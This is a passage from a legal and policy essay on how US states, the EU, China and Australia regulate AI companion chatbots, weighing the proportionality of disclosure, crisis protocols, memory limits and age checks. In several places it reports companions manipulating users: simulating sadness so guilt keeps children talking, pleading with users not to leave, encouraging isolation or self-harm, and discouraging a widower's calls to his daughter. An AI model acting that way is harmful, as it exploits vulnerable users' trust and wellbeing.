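A new EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a user could bring a claim without a physical injury. But its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A court hearing a claim over a companion's dangerous reply will have to decide whether the reply was information, like the horseradish advice, or a failure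 of the software to work safely.

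## Which rules for companions are proportionate

Legislatures are acting before courts have decided whether a companion's reply is speech, information or part of a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states, somewhat more than Virginia's researchers found. Many of the bills impose similar duties but cover very different ranges of products. A duty that makes sense for a romance app may make no sense for a math tutor, so whether a rule is proportionate depends partly on how the statute defines a companion.

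### How statutes define a companion

New York's 2025 companion law covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. California's definition depends more on what the system can do. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general chatbots as well as companion apps.

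A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law does not require a relationship. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

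The definitions give different results for a math tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes, the innkeeper whose lines a language model improvises, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT:

| Definition | Math tutor | Improvised innkeeper | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained relationship (New York, 2025) | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Able to meet social needs (California) | Covered if it also chats about the pupil's life | Exempt if she keeps to the game | Probably covered |
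| Adaptive responses (New York, 2026) | Covered unless a narrow exemption applies | Covered | Covered |
| Simulated conversation (Colorado and four others) | Covered unless a narrow exemption applies | Exempt if she is a limited game feature | Covered |

Small differences in the wording of exemptions can determine whether a companion law covers general assistants. New York's 2025 law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California exempts only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude that California's law appears to apply to ChatGPT and that New York's may not. They want legislatures to include general assistants because many of the worst reported cases involved one.

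New York's 2026 law exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance only if they cannot respond on any other topic. A math tutoring chatbot that responds when a pupil mentions her parents' divorce would lose the exemption. The safest way for an operator to keep it is to build a tutor that discusses only math, even when a pupil says she wants to die.

The 2026 law also has no exemption for games. If the improvised innkeeper tells a 15-year-old that she is afraid of the wolves, she presents herself as a fictional character with human emotions, which the law forbids. The scripted innkeeper may say the same sentence because generative AI didn't produce it. That difference is hard to defend, and an operator would raise it in a First Amendment challenge.

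A narrow definition misses most companion use, which takes place on general assistants, while a broad one covers AI tutors and innkeeper characters in video games. Legislatures can reduce the problem by using different definitions for different duties. A duty to give a crisis line number to someone who mentions suicide can sensibly apply to any system that can hold a conversation, and it places little burden on a tutor. A ban on remembering what the user said yesterday needs a much narrower definition.

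### The main models

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At the start of each interaction, and at least every three hours in long ones, they must also tell users that the companion is not human. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

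California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires a crisis protocol similar to New York's. As first enacted, it also required operators to tell known minors that they were talking to AI, and to tell other users only if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets injured people sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

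By September 2026, twelve states had companion laws, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve laws require disclosure and crisis protocols. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also protect minors, for example by limiting sexual content and designs that foster dependence. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Several states prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

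California then went much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, after votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4. Its sponsors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin on July 1. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, no longer contains the "ephemeral mode" of the June draft. It sets defaults that only a parent can change:

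- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or asking for money to keep the relationship going. Families can sue over actual harm, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and an emotional injury must amount to serious distress. None of the other AI and privacy bills from that session lets individuals sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

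SB 1119 is the only US companion law that requires both a risk assessment for children and independent audits, according to Tobey and colleagues in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). The first audits are due by 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue would have been far below that threshold.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids operators to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California nearly adopted a similar test in AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from any companion "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Newsom vetoed it. His veto message, quoted in a California Legislature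 analysis, called for an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

Suppose an operator's safeguards are so good that only one in 10 million replies to minors encourages self-harm. If the operator sends minors 10 million replies a day, this will happen about once a day. The operator may well have taken reasonable measures, which would satisfy SB 1119. But it also knows its bot is capable of the harm, so Connecticut's law, read literally, would forbid it to serve minors at all. A court could avoid that result by reading "capable" to require a substantial risk.

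Under the proposed EU KIDS Act, the test is instead whether a design that simulates a relationship is "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Likelihood is a better standard than capability because it allows for rare failures, though dependence is still hard to test for. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed on the proposal.

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft defined these as services that both simulate a personality and interact emotionally with users, so it probably would not cover an ordinary search assistant. It protected adults as well as children. It required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and barred them from stopping users who asked to leave. It also required a person to take over the conversation if a user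 spoke explicitly of suicide.

Australia's online safety code focuses on dangerous output. It requires providers to assess the risk that a system will generate restricted material, such as sexual content or instructions for self-harm, and to adopt age checks where the risk is high. Penalties can reach A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues consider the Australian model the most balanced because industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. But they would add rules on harmful relationships, which the code largely leaves out.

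### New York's twelve clauses

The second New York law, S9051B, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids operators to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve of them:

| Clause | What the chatbot may not do | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | Responsiveness |
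| (b) | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | Responsiveness |
| (c) | Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | Responsiveness, and sometimes optimization |
| (d) | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Optimization |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions without a prompt | Responsiveness |
| (f) | Use personal or health information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier | Personalization |
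| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Responsiveness |
| (h) | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists | Any of the three |
| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Harmful content |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help | Harmful content |
| (k) | Optimize engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails | Optimization |
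| (l) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Harmful content |

Clauses (a), (b), (c), (e) and (g) restrict what a chatbot's messages imply about the chatbot itself, such as that it has feelings or cares about a child. The label "responsiveness" is imprecise because the chatbot may still answer what the child has just said.

The harmful content clauses are the easiest to justify. Clause (j) would cover a reply telling a girl who has quarreled with her sister that nobody else understands her, if the reply encourages her to isolate herself. Training a companion to encourage return visits can produce such replies, so clause (j) may do more to address optimization than clause (k), which mentions it explicitly.

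Clause (k) is weak because it prohibits engagement optimization only when the optimization overrides the chatbot's own safety guardrails, so it barely restricts an operator that sets few guardrails. A companion trained solely to maximize return visits could comply as long as it stayed within the operator's own limits.

Clauses (a) to (c), by contrast, are too broad. A 16-year-old learning the part of Romeo could not rehearse with a chatbot playing Juliet, because Juliet is a fictional character with emotions. If a student asked which of two opening sentences works better, the chatbot could say that the second is shorter, but not "I prefer the second", because the clause on opinions applies even when the user asks for one.

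It is unclear which statements clause (d) covers. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot may tell a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." California restricts praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". This wording is also vague, but it allows warm praise for a real achievement.

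Clauses (e) and (f) together could also interfere with suicide prevention. If a teenager's warning signs appear over several weeks, clause (f) may stop the chatbot from connecting them, and clause (e) may stop it from asking how she feels. An operator could argue that a separate safety system is not a feature of the companion, but the statute does not expressly exclude such systems.

Brinsa, again drawing on the Future of Privacy Forum, also notes that New York's 2025 law counts unprompted emotional questions and memory of personal matters among the features that define a companion, while the 2026 law treats both as unsafe for minors. A product with the features that made it a companion in 2025 can therefore hardly be lawful for minors in 2027. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from October 2025, proposed to ban companions for minors explicitly, which would at least have let legislators debate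 the ban itself.

New York's law sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum cannot tell whether a single unexpected reply is enough to violate the law. The phrase "design features" suggests that the fault must lie in the design, but the law has no equivalent of California's "reasonable measures" wording to settle the question.

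### The peanut allergy

The Future of Privacy Forum's best example, which Brinsa also reports, concerns clause (f). A child tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, and on Tuesday she asks about a candy bar that contains them. Her allergy is health information that she disclosed in a previous session more than 12 hours earlier, so the chatbot might not be allowed to use it to warn her.

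An operator could partly avoid the problem by having the chatbot list common allergens for everyone who asks about candy. This works less well if the child asks what snack to take on a hike. A chatbot that cannot use information about the child's allergy might suggest a peanut butter sandwich, unless it asks about allergies every time.

The chatbot may have to disregard even information less than 12 hours old, because the ban also covers anything from "any previous user session". The law does not define a session. If closing the app ends one, the chatbot could have to disregard the allergy ten minutes later.

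California avoids this result by defining "persistent conversational memory", which its default turns off, to exclude "information necessary to ensure the child's safety". The chatbot can remember the child's allergy while disregarding what she said about a boy in her class. New York's version restricts more than it needs to, since a rule with a safety exception would protect her privacy almost as well. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should use them to clarify that chatbots may remember safety information, though a regulation may not be able to create an exception that the statute lacks.

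### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the New York law are mainly worried about exploitation. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the children talking. Levy reported that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Steyer says that three in four teenagers use AI companions. That figure apparently counts anyone who has tried one, and far fewer use one daily.

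California's sponsors also want to act before the products become entrenched. Senator Steve Padilla spoke of preventing "another repeat of the social media disaster" in his office's *A Victory for Children*. This is a reasonable argument for acting on incomplete evidence, especially where a measure imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, but it is weaker support for a rule that removes most of what a product does.

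ITIF, the think tank that opposes rules on addictive design, points out in *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) that children are not the only people who use companions or benefit from them. This is a good objection to rules that burden adults to protect children. It is a weaker objection to SB 1119, which mostly restricts children's accounts, though adults may have to show that they are adults.

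Business groups have been more hostile to New York's approach than to California's. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill "imposes strict liability on non-deceptive conduct", and asked legislators to give the 2025 law time to work first. The enacted law drops the private lawsuits that the council feared, but the objection about strict liability still applies. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that operators might restrict tutoring and homework tools. Its members have an obvious interest, but the wording of the exemptions supports the warning.

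In California, by contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March draft unless legislators amended it, while calling it "an important step in the right direction". Legislators substantially revised the bill, and the enacted law no longer mentions punitive damages and sets an explicit standard of reasonable measures for most harmful replies.

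Privacy analysts don't fit as clearly on either side. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states might copy either California or New York. She worries that under New York's law nobody knows "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An operator that cannot tell where that line is will probably make its chatbot colder with every minor, including those a warmer one would have helped.

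### Applying the four steps

The last step of the proportionality test, which weighs a rule's gains against its costs, often gives different answers for minors and adults:

| Rule | Aim | Does it help? | Is it narrow enough? | Worth the cost for minors? | Worth the cost for adults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Prevent confusion about what the user is talking to | Yes, for users who are unsure | Yes, if it is one notice and an honest answer when asked | Yes | Yes, but repeated reminders are unproven |
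| Crisis protocols | Prevent suicide and self-harm | Probably | Referral is; alerting others needs a higher threshold | Yes | Yes, for referral |
| Ban on manipulative exits | Let users leave when they want to | Yes | Yes, if it exempts role-play an adult asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Memory limits | Protect privacy and reduce dependence | Privacy, yes; dependence, unknown | Only with a safety exception | Yes, as a default | No, if users control the memory |
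| Ban on simulated emotion | Prevent false beliefs and dependence | Uncertain | No, if it covers fiction | Only for claims of real feeling and for romance | No |
| Age checks | Apply children's rules to children | Partly | Depends on the method | Yes, where the risk is serious | Only if they reveal little about the user |
| General duty of care | Cover harms that no list predicts | Probably | Only if it defines the harm | Yes, for serious harm | Yes, for serious harm, with more room for choice |

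These judgments apply to typical versions of each rule. A badly drafted crisis protocol could still fail a proportionality test, and a carefully drafted memory limit for adults might pass one.

### Rules for minors

Of these rules, crisis protocols have the strongest aim, and the need is large. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. But no system detects such conversations perfectly. Suppose 1,500 of a million teenage users are at risk in a given week, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

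Showing a crisis line number to the other 9,985 does little harm. Telling their parents that they may be suicidal could do a lot of harm, especially to a teenager whose parents are causing her distress. SB 1119 sensibly requires a referral to a crisis service in general, but reserves further steps for a "credible and imminent threat". Even then, an operator can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, and should not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

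Turning off memory by default is also reasonable for a young child, who is unlikely to understand what an operator can do with her secrets. The rule is a greater burden on older minors. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account cannot change the default, even if she wants the chatbot to remember her disability. New York's twelve clauses apply to her exactly as they do to a 7-year-old, while California lets users of 16 and over continue stored conversations, provided the operator does not use these to build a lasting profile.

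California's time limits have weaker support, because minutes of use are a poor measure of harm. A lonely child can also use up her two hours on one company's chatbot and switch to another's. But a parent can change the limits, so they are less restrictive than a fixed cap would be.

A ban on simulated emotion could be proportionate for minors if it covered only sincere claims. California's law comes fairly close, since it concerns claims that "the companion chatbot" is conscious or has emotions. An operator could argue that a chatbot playing Juliet is expressing the character's emotions, not making a claim about itself. The separate ban on romantic interest can be justified with less evidence about dependence, because few parents would accept an adult stranger courting their child in a private chat, and a company has no better reason to offer a product that does the same.

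All of these rules require some way to identify minors. In California, an operator must determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong explain that the operating system will collect a user's age at account setup and give apps only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This reveals much less than a passport does. On the web, where the age bracket is not available, draft regulations allow face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's unsupported claim.

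### Rules for adults

Age checks mostly burden adults, who gain little from them. New York's 2026 law forbids the twelve features for every user until the operator has checked that the user is not a minor. An adult who refuses the check gets a companion that cannot offer an opinion or use what she told it yesterday. Operators must offer at least one method that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, which reduces the burden considerably.

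The rule would apply even to the state's own ElliQ program for older people if ElliQ uses generative AI to converse. Its maker would then have to establish that an 80-year-old user is an adult before the device could ask about hip pain she had the day before. The program's enrollment records could probably prove her age, if the attorney general accepts them as a method.

For adults, a ban on simulated emotion fails the third step of the proportionality test. Someone who pays for an affectionate companion, knowing that it is software, has chosen a kind of fiction. A ban would also suddenly remove existing companions' personalities, and the reactions of Replika's users in 2023 showed how much that can hurt. A rule against false emotional appeals for money would address the worst use of simulated feeling while still allowing the fiction.

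Limits on what a companion may remember about an adult are similarly disproportionate, because a user who can see, correct and delete those memories doesn't need the state to delete them for her. Restrictions on selling the record or using it in advertising are easier to justify, because they don't take away anything she uses the companion for.

The strongest evidence about adults comes from experiments on manipulative goodbyes, yet the state laws mostly limit their rules on emotional manipulation to minors. China's draft was better because its rule on exits protected users of any age. Banning companions from pleading with users to stay would barely burden an honest operator, and an adult who wants a needy character could ask for one.

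### A general duty of care

Every list of prohibited behavior leaves something out. Fraser and colleagues divide existing rules into three kinds: "locks and blocks", such as age checks and content filters; rules about harmful relationships; and procedures that hold providers accountable, such as audits. They want all three, but argue that even together these would not deal with the operator's power over people who rely on it. They propose an open-ended duty of care that would require operators to respond to users' vulnerability as it arises, even if no statute lists the risk.

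The proposal fills a gap, because a claim of undue influence could not help the widower if he had stopped calling his daughter but had paid nothing extra. Under a duty of care, he could argue that a careful operator would have noticed the companion discouraging the calls.

He would still need to show an injury that the law recognizes. A lost habit of calling may matter a great deal to him, but courts have little practice in valuing such a loss, as the Medlens found when they sued over their dog. An operator would also struggle to know what the duty required. Its lawyers might advise it to cut off anyone who seemed too attached, since a user without access cannot become more dependent on the companion, but this would cause the kind of loss that companion users grieve over.

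A draft of SB 1119 contained a more workable version. It would have required operators to ensure that a companion did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. These included foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe psychological harm that would affect a reasonable child. The enacted law drops this general duty but keeps the definitions and requires operators to assess and reduce these risks.

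That draft duty was closer to proportionate than either a fully open-ended duty or New York's list. It specified the harm without listing every sentence that might cause it, and the word "unreasonable" allowed for the one reply in 10 million that good safeguards miss. An equivalent duty for adults should be narrower, because adults may choose risks that a parent would refuse for a child. It could cover serious harm that an operator's own tests or records had revealed and that the operator then did nothing to reduce.
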